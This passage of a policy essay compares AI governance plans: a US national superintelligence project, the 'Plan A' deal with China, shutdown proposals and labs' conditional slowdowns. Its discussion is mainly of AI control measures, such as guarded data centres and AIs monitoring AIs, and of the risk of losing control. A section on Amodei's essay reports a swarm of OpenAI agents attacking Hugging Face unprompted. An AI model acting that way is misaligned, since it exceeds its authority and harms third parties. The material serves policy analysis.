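Aschenbrenner leaves some room for doubt when he says that "at the very least" the odds of a good enough treaty seem slim. The argument from breakout is much stronger than his reference to climate treaties, which adds little because a country that cheats on its emissions gains no power to dominate the others.

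### The offer to rivals

Aschenbrenner does want an international agreement once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would then offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime. He expects them to agree because they would know they couldn't win, and he wants Washington to make the offer before they try to sabotage the American project in desperation.

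*The Project* also proposes a separate arrangement for allies, modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members might join an equivalent for AI. For the wider world, including dictatorships, the paper proposes a regime modeled on Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted restrictions on dangerous uses would receive civilian benefits and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with superintelligence. The United States would enforce the regime if necessary.

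A large lead would also let developers slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner suggests that they might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or give much of their compute to alignment research. The United States could do this with a two-year lead, but would almost certainly keep going if its lead were only two months. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the American lead was about six months, so a single six-month pause would have used up all of it. The plan needs a much longer lead than the United States seems to have had, which is why Aschenbrenner emphasizes stopping theft so heavily.

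The nuclear precedent supports Aschenbrenner less than he suggests when he says it shows the only path that has worked. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, when both had large arsenals. That treaty was an agreement between armed rivals to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas under Aschenbrenner's deal the United States would ask its main rival to give up. Aschenbrenner could answer that the American nuclear monopoly was never a decisive advantage in his sense, since the Soviet Union could expect to end it within a few years.

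But the more decisive the American advantage, the harder it is to believe the guarantee of noninterference that comes with it. If the United States could disarm China at will, nothing would stop a later president from breaking the guarantee. If it couldn't yet do so, China might prefer to keep racing or attack the data centres while it still could. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for a first strike in this period, but he doesn't explain how Washington would make its guarantee credible.

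### Other advocates and their reasons

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's manuscript appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea. Its first recommendation, as quoted by MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and wanted the Pentagon to give the work national priority.

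The commissioners reasoned mainly from economic and military rivalry. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. This is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, because a country that loses ground can recover later. The commission favoured partnerships with private companies and gave no specific investment plan. Congress did not have to follow the advice. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) noted wide support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new administration intended to regulate AI much.

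*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the practical side of a national project. Harris and Harris wrote it for Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security risks of AI. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, laboratory researchers and former special forces soldiers. They think America has no lead until somebody secures the laboratories, which is a harsher conclusion than Aschenbrenner's. On the present course, they think the most likely outcome may be that China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals the model, sabotages the company's data centres and finishes building superintelligence itself.

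In November 2024 Harris and Harris took former special forces operators around a large AI data centre. One operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that would put the $2 billion site out of action for at least six months, and the site's head of security agreed on the repair time. Many of the parts a data centre needs come from China, which could tamper with them or delay delivery. A single Taiwanese company makes 70% of the supply of a small chip that can monitor and control a server even when it is switched off, and Harris and Harris expect Chinese intelligence to target the company.

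They propose new data centres on empty land far from cities, designed to resist spies and saboteurs, because teams that studied existing sites concluded that they couldn't be upgraded to do so. Suppliers would move production of critical parts to the United States. The project would vet its staff more thoroughly and more quickly than the government's ordinary clearance process does. Many leading researchers are foreign, and Chinese officials can put pressure on anyone with relatives in China, but the project would lose much of its talent if it excluded all these people.

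Harris and Harris also want offensive counterintelligence from the first day, with American agencies disrupting Chinese AI projects as well as protecting American ones. They think defence alone would fail. If China destroyed the secure data centre, for example, researchers would have to move to a less secure one, where the model would be easier to steal. They would first delay China, then secure American research, and only then push ahead towards a superintelligence that people can control.

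Harris and Harris do not assume that a superintelligence can be controlled. The 12 current and former researchers they asked typically put the chance of losing control between 10% and 80%. Harris and Harris therefore want leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to approve major training runs jointly, and they want the project to be able to stop. They even hope that better intelligence and the ability to delay China would let the United States choose not to build superintelligence at all.

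Harris and Harris are more cautious about money and management than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Most of the officials and specialists they consulted doubted that a government could handle the day-to-day running of frontier AI research. Harris and Harris would give the Department of Energy a supervisory role and leave much of the work to companies. Private investors would keep funding more capable AI in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

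Much of this is hard to check, because most interviewees are anonymous and the published version is heavily redacted. The evidence also supports better security more clearly than it supports a national project. Owners could block the cheap attack on the data centre for a few hundred thousand dollars, and Harris and Harris say their main lines of effort are worthwhile even without a project. Timing is also a problem. In April 2025 they thought work on a secure site might need to begin within months. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a site begun at the end of 2026 could easily open too late.

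They reject cooperation with China for a different reason from Aschenbrenner's, which is that it would depend on trust. No national security professional they spoke to took the idea seriously, given Russia's violations of a missile treaty and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. But they would consider an agreement that required no trust, enforced by tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown built into AI chips, and they want the project to help develop that technology. Reliable monitoring would answer their objection but only part of Aschenbrenner's, because a government could still withdraw openly and race.

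Other people want state control or American advantage without this whole package. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from RAND, a policy research institute, for securing an American advantage while keeping several options open. The strategy includes funding AI safety, monitoring foreign progress and developing ways to verify agreements. On the left, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for expropriating the AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. A government that nationalised AI for Ackerman's reasons would have no obvious motive to race China.

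### How far the United States had moved by December 2026

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy runs the mission. Harris and Harris had picked the same department to supervise a superintelligence project. To speed up discovery in science and engineering, the department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train models for scientific work, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. AI companies take part as partners, but the order doesn't set AGI as a goal or put the companies' own training under government direction.

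The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was a much more direct intervention, but it only restricted foreigners' access to two models. With it, the government claimed one power a national project would have, deciding who may use a frontier model, but didn't take over the models or decide what Anthropic would train next. The order is also a poor start for Aschenbrenner's coalition of democracies, because it excludes British and Japanese citizens along with Chinese ones.

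In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to the *Washington Examiner*. It is a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that the White House sees advanced AI as a security matter, much as Aschenbrenner predicted. A task force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but building superintelligence would take researchers, chips and data centres, and in late 2026 companies still controlled nearly all of those that mattered.

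The United States does not yet have the national project Aschenbrenner described. The leading laboratories haven't merged, and their researchers haven't moved to a secure government site. His forecast runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed, but so far the government has acted as a customer and a gatekeeper. That fits the comparison with steel and electricity at least as well as the comparison with the atomic bomb.

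Since 2024 Aschenbrenner has become an investor and now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes his letter of 24 November 2026 to the fund's investors. Its 2028 forecast is earlier than the 2030 date in his manuscript, and he expects most of today's companies to lose their value along the way. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. It is betting on Anthropic, so he now has a financial interest in how the government treats a private AI company. This is consistent with his forecast of a national project, in which companies would remain as contractors or partners.

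### Does the argument help to create the race?

In international relations, securitisation means that leaders or experts present an issue as a threat to survival, and so win acceptance for emergency measures that normal politics would reject. Critics think Aschenbrenner did this to AI. He treats a race with China as a fact that Americans must respond to, but his manuscript may have made the race more likely. If Chinese officials read influential Americans saying that superintelligence will let the United States overpower every rival, they have a good reason to build it first. American officials also have less reason to try for a treaty if the same people call one fanciful.

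His own text partly supports the critics. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI, and advised Americans to assume a full Chinese effort. He was recommending an all-out response to a programme he expected but had not observed. Harris and Harris credit him with bringing the idea of a superintelligence project into the mainstream. The commission made its recommendation only months later, though the timing alone doesn't prove that he caused it.

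Companies may also benefit from talk of a race. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the story of an existential contest with China a convenient shield against efforts to limit the technology industry's power. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) objects more broadly to the influence of nuclear analogies on AI policy. A motive to exaggerate a threat is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't show that the threat isn't real.

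The best reply is that China is racing anyway. Harris and Harris point to Chinese spying on American laboratories, China's push to make its own AI chips, and its plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, worth about $137 billion at market exchange rates or $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. They doubt that Beijing could push much harder than it does now. On this view, toning down American rhetoric would change little, because China can see what AI does and work out its military value for itself.

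This evidence shows that China competes hard in AI. But an argument about decisive advantage needs the Chinese government to be trying to build superintelligence in order to dominate other countries, and it is less clear that it was doing so in 2025. The trillion-yuan plan became public within days of Stargate, OpenAI's huge data centre project, so it might be partly a response to American plans, although an investment programme of that size takes more than a week to design. Harris and Harris themselves say that a national project would invite China to speed up and would use too much energy to hide. If China can still speed up, American choices still affect the race.

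The critique applies much more to some parts of the programme than to others. A public drive for military dominance, or a campaign to sabotage Chinese data centres, would give Beijing new reasons to race. Better security at American laboratories would give it hardly any, and would also help a treaty, since inspectors can't enforce a limit on models that thieves have already copied.

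## Proposals between a halt and a race

Many people who expect AGI within a few years want neither a halt nor a national project. Kokotajlo rejects racing because he thinks AI systems will more likely than not turn on people if the current race continues. He doesn't recommend a halt either, because he doubts that governments could keep AI development stopped for decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to argue that nobody could slow AI down much, but in September 2026 he called for slowing it down.

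### The terms of Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented Plan A, a recommendation rather than a forecast, as a year-by-year story. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries still follow their own interests. Without Plan A's deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

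In one scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States makes a deal with China in 2029. Development stops for about six months while the two governments set up inspections, then resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. Development stops again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts but cheaper and much faster. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

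Kokotajlo explains the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal bans intelligence explosions, so that AI keeps improving at roughly its historical pace. It also requires total research transparency, with companies publishing their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, as well as what goes on in their research data centres, while conversations with customers stay private. This transparency could help outsiders spot unsafe practices, or a model that its developer had secretly trained to favour a politician. Slower progress and open research would also let other companies and countries catch up, which is meant to prevent one company or president from commanding the only army of capable AI systems.

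Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. It would watch what the others did, and complain, bargain or threaten when it saw something alarming.

The plan also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about two years and a hundredfold in about four, so a race that restarted after a few years of peace would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Under the plan, both sides would therefore be able to destroy any data centre built after the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's chips. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could disable the site without attacking the owner's homeland. Kyle Corbitt, one of many critics quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*,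 can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on those terms.

Plan A gets most of its AI progress from additional chips and aims to limit new methods, because nobody can destroy an algorithm once people know it. Davidson worries that the accumulated chips could drive an explosion in AI capabilities later. Kokotajlo thinks the concern is reasonable and would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres and allowed more algorithmic progress. He prefers the published version because governments can reverse it and because he expects larger models of familiar kinds to be less dangerous than new kinds of model.

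The long pause in the 2030s is for solving alignment. The AI systems might not be fully trustworthy by then, so companies would keep them in guarded data centres, have other companies' AI systems watch them, and hire people to attack the defences. Researchers would use these systems to build AI honest enough to do alignment research unsupervised, then run many copies of it. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably fail even with a decade, but a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might succeed in a few years. If they don't, the pause can continue indefinitely.

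If they do, Alexander says, governments would give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people would keep control of ordinary policy. The handover is a lot to ask of any government, and Kokotajlo admits that the ending alarmed many readers.

Change would still be fast in the decade before it. The authors expect economic output to double every year at times and only 8% of Americans to have paid work by 2036 or 2037, with a public dividend replacing wages. They include this abundance partly because they expect expert-level AI to produce it, but it also gives both governments a reason to stay in the deal.

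### The authors' odds

The AI Futures Project estimates a 5–20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse, and he puts the risk of losing control in a race above 50%. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would halt development, consider even a 10% chance of extinction too high, so they could reject Plan A even if they accepted Kokotajlo's estimate of its risk.

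Kokotajlo's biggest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first few years, before they have much experience. After that he worries about the deal breaking down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

The team has also tested its ideas in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In about two games that failed, governments limited compute without requiring transparency. Researchers made little progress on alignment over several years, and then a new US administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

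These games help find ways a deal could fail, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is to succeed. The players know what the organisers are worried about, there have been only ten games, and the Plan A games start after the hardest step, which is getting both governments to want an agreement.

The timing looks like a more serious problem, because by November Kokotajlo's group expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, two years before the deal in the story. A ban on intelligence explosions in 2029 could easily come after one had happened. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. He thinks China would take the offer more seriously if American companies already bore some of the burden, and that the regulation would give the United States some protection immediately.

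### The other plans

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives:

- Plan D is the default. Companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can and put AI in charge of more and more research and military work.
- Plan C, "burn the lead", has the United States regulate AI and slow down, but only by the few months it can afford without letting China overtake it.
- Plan B adds attacks on Chinese AI, including sabotage, to make the lead last longer.
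- Plan S, "shut it all down", is an indefinite halt.

Aschenbrenner's national project is close to Plan C, because he wants a lead long enough to spend some of it on safety. Harris and Harris are closer to Plan B, because they want American agencies to disrupt Chinese projects from the start. In all three of the AI Futures Project's race scenarios, negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let China check American compliance, so the group doesn't assume that China would be the one to wreck a deal.

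Plan B uses sabotage to keep the United States ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead want the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from getting too far ahead, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Plan A's destroyable data centres are based on some of the same reasoning, but both sides would agree in advance on what the other may destroy.

### Plan A or a shutdown?

The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously, and in the discussion of the launch post one of the authors said it might be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A mainly because they don't expect a halt to last. Alexander points out that Russia and the United States maintained nuclear arms treaties for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran, he notes, lasted barely two years. If a halt collapsed after 20 years in which nobody had learned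 much about alignment, the world would be back in the same race.

A halt lets a secret project catch up while everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects can keep advancing and stay ahead of any secret project that uses the few chips inspectors miss. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt, so enforcing it would get harder each year. Alexander adds that a long delay would expose people to other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

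Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he predicts that people and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He thinks an honest assessment would probably find that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, and that people would push on regardless. But he doesn't regard trying Plan A as certain death, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

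Kokotajlo and Soares disagree about whether expert-level AI can help with alignment before anyone knows how to align it. Kokotajlo thinks strict security and mutual monitoring would get honest work out of imperfect systems. Soares expects the work to look convincing but be wrong. A few more years of transparency wouldn't necessarily settle it, because a flawed alignment theory that convinces the researchers would probably convince their regulators too.

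Another defender of a shutdown, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, disputes that it would be fragile. The commenter proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip those factories. The commenter argues that if the halt later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models would still take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again. The commenter also thinks officials are much better at controlling factories than ideas. In the commenter's example, an Indian company under Plan A might publish a vague paper about a small improvement, rivals would copy the improvement within weeks, and no president would threaten a war over it.

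One of the authors replied that this version of Plan S might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world that had given up advanced computing. After a decade of progress, the project might be close to automating AI research. The commenter answered that chips tend to fail after about five years and the project couldn't replace them, and that a secret superintelligence would have less to seize in such a world than under Plan A, where robot factories and huge data centres would already exist.

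The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, at least if governments can dismantle the supply chain. But destroying the world's most valuable industry would take more political will than supervising it, and the companies and their shareholders would fight it harder. The commenter argues that Plan A would also cause a huge stock market crash at the start, perhaps 30–50% as large as the crash from dismantling the industry.

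The two sides also disagree about openness. Another commenter wants to restrict the spread of AI research, because the field has advanced mostly through published discoveries and total transparency would spread any dangerous breakthrough to everyone. The plan's transparency is meant to discourage companies from investing in discoveries they can't keep to themselves. Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has since accepted that transparency won't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowing will have to come from regulators.

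Some supporters of a long halt would use it to make people more intelligent through gene editing or brain implants, because they think smarter people would handle superintelligence better. Kokotajlo doubts this, partly because many people racing to build AI are already very intelligent. He also thinks substantially raising the intelligence of whole populations would take at least 40 years.

The two camps disagree mostly about how long an agreement can last. Kokotajlo says he might advocate something like Plan S if he became convinced that deals could hold for decades, but would want something faster than Plan A if he thought even a ten-year deal required blind trust in the Chinese government. The same doubt applies to the long pause in Plan A, so the plan is more stable than a halt only if alignment researchers finish in time. If alignment turned out to be very hard, governments would have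 to keep AI at expert level indefinitely, with far more chips in the world and far more profit available to anyone who broke the rules.

### The companies' conditional slowdown

A conditional slowdown is restraint that a company or country offers if its rivals accept the same limits and checks on compliance. Until mid-2026, Anthropic's leaders mostly argued for something closer to Plan C. Amodei had written that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement against them. He proposed extending the American lead, especially by keeping advanced chips out of China, so that American companies could spend some time on safety without falling behind.

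In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might become able to design its own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and the median respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated that they produced about four times as much work with AI as without it. An Anthropic cofounder wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, Semafor reported.

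Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes Anthropic's proposal as a collective pause that would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. Anthropic didn't offer to pause alone, because it thought this would only change which company was in front. It also kept helping the United States compete. Goldstein dates the reports of its offensive cyber work for the National Security Agency to the same month as the proposal. The two positions are compatible if the company wants to stay ahead until everyone agrees to slow down, but Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that an offer made alongside cyberattacks is sincere.

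The idea then spread to the other laboratories. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 of them had signed it within about two days. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

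That restraint probably explains much of its support. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign if they thought governments should prepare to act, even if they didn't think it was time to act or disagreed about the dangers. The 1,200 signatures are therefore good evidence that AI researchers want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development, but weak evidence that they want governments to do so yet.

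Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each AI company might prefer that all of them slow down, but would lose ground by slowing down alone. A promise to slow down only if the others do removes the fear of being the only one, but it can also leave every company waiting for the others, so that the slowdown never starts even though they all sincerely favour it.

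### Amodei's essay and the responses

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, went further and said that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls this a real reversal and summarises what changed Amodei's mind. AI systems were already helping to build their successors across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei still thinks the 2023 public letter calling for a pause was premature, because the models at the time couldn't act as coherent agents.

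He does not want a halt, because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years and that authoritarian governments may build it if careful companies don't. He expects progress to feel fast even after a slowdown.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the steps. Anthropic would immediately give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Leading companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, in rising order of difficulty:

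1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

Only the evaluators' access was unconditional. The limits on progress depend on rival companies and government, and the speed limit also depends on China. The speed limit resembles Plan A's ban on intelligence explosions, but it does not require research to be published or include a plan for destroying data centres if the agreement fails.

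Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares it to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. His argument works if both countries slow down. If the United States halved its pace alone and China kept going at full speed, a six-month American lead would disappear in a year. But Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies depend so heavily on American discoveries that slowing American research would slow them too. If Kokotajlo is right, the United States could do much more on its own than the companies suggest.

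Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called outside evaluators with that level of access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from antitrust law, before addressing safety. (Competitors that agree to limit their products may break that law.) Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

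OpenAI had already made a larger sacrifice by pausing parts of its development of leading models after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Yet OpenAI kept competing hard on its other work, and in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a major advance towards AGI.

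In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily towards them. The company was still asking for the rules that would bind its competitors. METR's assessment, published the same month, found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Much of the speedup came before the September essay, and Anthropic had never promised to slow down alone, so it hadn't broken its word. But the assessment shows that the offer had achieved little by then.

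### The charge of self-interest

Companies that call for a slowdown have plenty to gain from one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asks whether Anthropic's June report was marketing, since it came only weeks after the company described another model as too powerful to release. Warning that a product may soon be dangerously capable can help sell it. A common limit on the pace of development would also help whichever companies were ahead when it began, and expensive safety rules would keep out smaller ones. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when their leaders called for caution.

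Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of profit and has warned about these risks since it was founded, even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. A better reply to these accusations is that many of the people making the case don't benefit in the same way. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found the agreement among staff at rival companies striking. A speed limit would hurt those whose employers were behind. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI said it would postpone its share sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety.

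Either self-interest or a sincere fear of falling behind a less careful rival could explain why the companies prefer limits that apply to everyone. Their unconditional commitments are better evidence of their motives, and so far those commitments are modest. Evaluators with badges could learn a great deal, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how a company can limit what the public learns. Amodei admits that in Anthropic's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

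Kokotajlo suggests a rule that would be harder on the companies. They could use no more than 20% of their compute for research and development, and the other 80% would serve customers. He would like the US government to impose it, and thinks some researchers at the companies are interested. The rule would slow research directly while leaving most of the revenue intact, and auditors could check compliance without first deciding how dangerous any model is.

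## How further beliefs turn the same timelines into opposite plans

Two people who both expect AGI in 2027 can still disagree about how likely the winner of a race is to lose control of the AI, how bad a rival's victory would be, and whether an agreement would hold. Fairly ordinary differences on these questions are enough to lead one of them to support a halt and the other a national project.

### A simple model of the choice

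The model below is an original illustration with made-up inputs, and nobody in either camp has endorsed it. In it, the United States chooses between running a national project and seeking a halt. An outcome scores 0 if people lose control of superintelligence and 1 if the United States builds a superintelligence it can control.

- **m** is the chance that whoever wins the race loses control.
- **w** is the chance that the United States wins.
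- **v** is the value of a victory by a rival that keeps control.
- **q** is the chance that an agreement is reached and holds, if the United States seeks one.
- **T** is the value of a world in which it holds.
- **w′** is the chance that the United States wins after an agreement fails. It is lower than w because the country slowed down and its rival didn't.

The project is worth P = (1 − m)(w + (1 − w)v), which is the chance that the winner keeps control multiplied by the average value of the two possible victories. A failed agreement leads to the same race with worse odds, so it is worth F = (1 − m)(w′ + (1 − w′)v). Seeking an agreement is worth qT + (1 − q)F, and this beats the project when

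q > (P − F) / (T − F).

Suppose w is 0.8, w′ is 0.5, v is 0.3 and T is 0.85. T is below 1 because a halt would deny people some of AI's benefits, and because even MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of a lasting bad regime under a halt as medium. If m is 50%, the project is worth 0.43. An agreement that held would add 0.42 to that, and one that failed would subtract 0.105, so seeking an agreement is the better plan if its chance of success is above 20%. That threshold rises to 71% if m is 10% and falls to 3% if m is 90%.

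So two people who agree on everything about China, and who both give a treaty a 30% chance of holding, could still want opposite policies because one puts m at 10% and the other at 50%.

### What else changes the required odds

The table gives the value of q needed to justify seeking an agreement when one other input changes.

| Assumption | m = 10% | m = 50% | m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 71% | 20% | 3% |
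| Failure costs little (w′ = 0.7) | 45% | 8% | 1% |
| Failure costs a lot (w′ = 0.2) | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Rival's victory as bad as losing control (v = 0) | 68% | 25% | 4% |
| Rival's victory fairly tolerable (v = 0.6) | 83% | 13% | 2% |

If the United States could rejoin the race with most of its lead intact after a failed attempt at a treaty, the attempt would be worth making even if it was unlikely to succeed.

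The effect of v changes direction at m = 15%. At m = 50%, people who dread a Chinese victory need better odds before they will risk a treaty than people who could live with either winner. At m = 10%, they need slightly lower odds, because people who could live with either winner have little to fear from a race and would give up some of AI's benefits under a halt.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of a government with v at zero. The government sees a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it will build, accepting a 10% risk to human survival. If it put the chance of China building one at 5%, it would not build.

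The model also sets the value of an American victory at 1, which Katzke and Futerman give good reason to doubt. A system that could overpower other countries' armed forces would give the few people who control it a similar advantage over everyone else at home. If that danger reduces the value to 0.6, the required q at m = 10% falls from 71% to 18%, a bigger change than any in the table. People who favour a national project therefore need to trust the American government as well as distrust the Chinese one.

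### The differences MIRI lists

Scher and colleagues answer objections to their draft agreement to explain how it differs from other plans, and most of their answers concern one of the model's terms.

They expect m to be high partly because they doubt that AI can do the alignment research for us. Early AGI may be unable to solve the problems quickly, or too untrustworthy to be given the job, and building something more capable would add to the danger. They defend a long halt by appealing to T, because governments would also need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if alignment turned out to be easy.

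Treaty supporters give several answers about q. They want inspectors to find existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the world's total. They concede that a country could break out faster if members kept their chips than if they destroyed them, but they are optimistic that verification and political will can compensate.

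No answer covers the possibility that the United States wins the race, keeps control and is better off for it. The list therefore leaves out w and v, which matter a great deal to Aschenbrenner. This looks like a serious omission to someone who puts m at 10%. But if m is 90%, the required q stays between 1% and 5% in every row of the table, so there is little reason to argue about who would win.

### Shorter timelines strengthen both arguments

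Shorter timelines make a treaty harder to get but more valuable. Governments have less time to negotiate and set up inspections, so q falls, and researchers have less time to work on alignment, so m rises. Scher thinks that racing to stay ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

Suppose two officials both put m at 30% and q at 40%. The required q is 37%, so both narrowly favour a treaty. Then they read new evidence that AGI is a year closer than they thought:

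- One official mostly worries that alignment won't be ready. This official raises m to 60% and lowers q to 30%. The required q falls to 14%, so the case for a treaty is now much stronger.
- The other mostly worries that the inspectors won't be ready. This official raises m only to 35% but lowers q to 15%. The required q is 32%, so this official switches to the project.

Both camps have reacted sensibly to the same news, so I don't expect better forecasts to bring them together. METR's findings could easily have made each camp more confident.

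Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the timing more formally for RAND. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and AGI may or may not arrive. If each country has to stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × (g − c) < r.

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, g is what a country expects to gain by speeding up alone, and c is the harm to both countries from a risky AGI. The last term, r, which may be negative, is how much more a country earns from ordinary AI progress in each round by going slowly than by speeding up alone.

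Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Their formula gives this result only if g is larger than c. If c is larger, the left side is negative, and an early arrival makes restraint easier to sustain, because a country that cheats profits for fewer rounds before the shared disaster. In this model, short timelines make racing more attractive to countries that see AGI mainly as a prize, and restraint more attractive to those that see it mainly as a danger.

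### Desirable or achievable?

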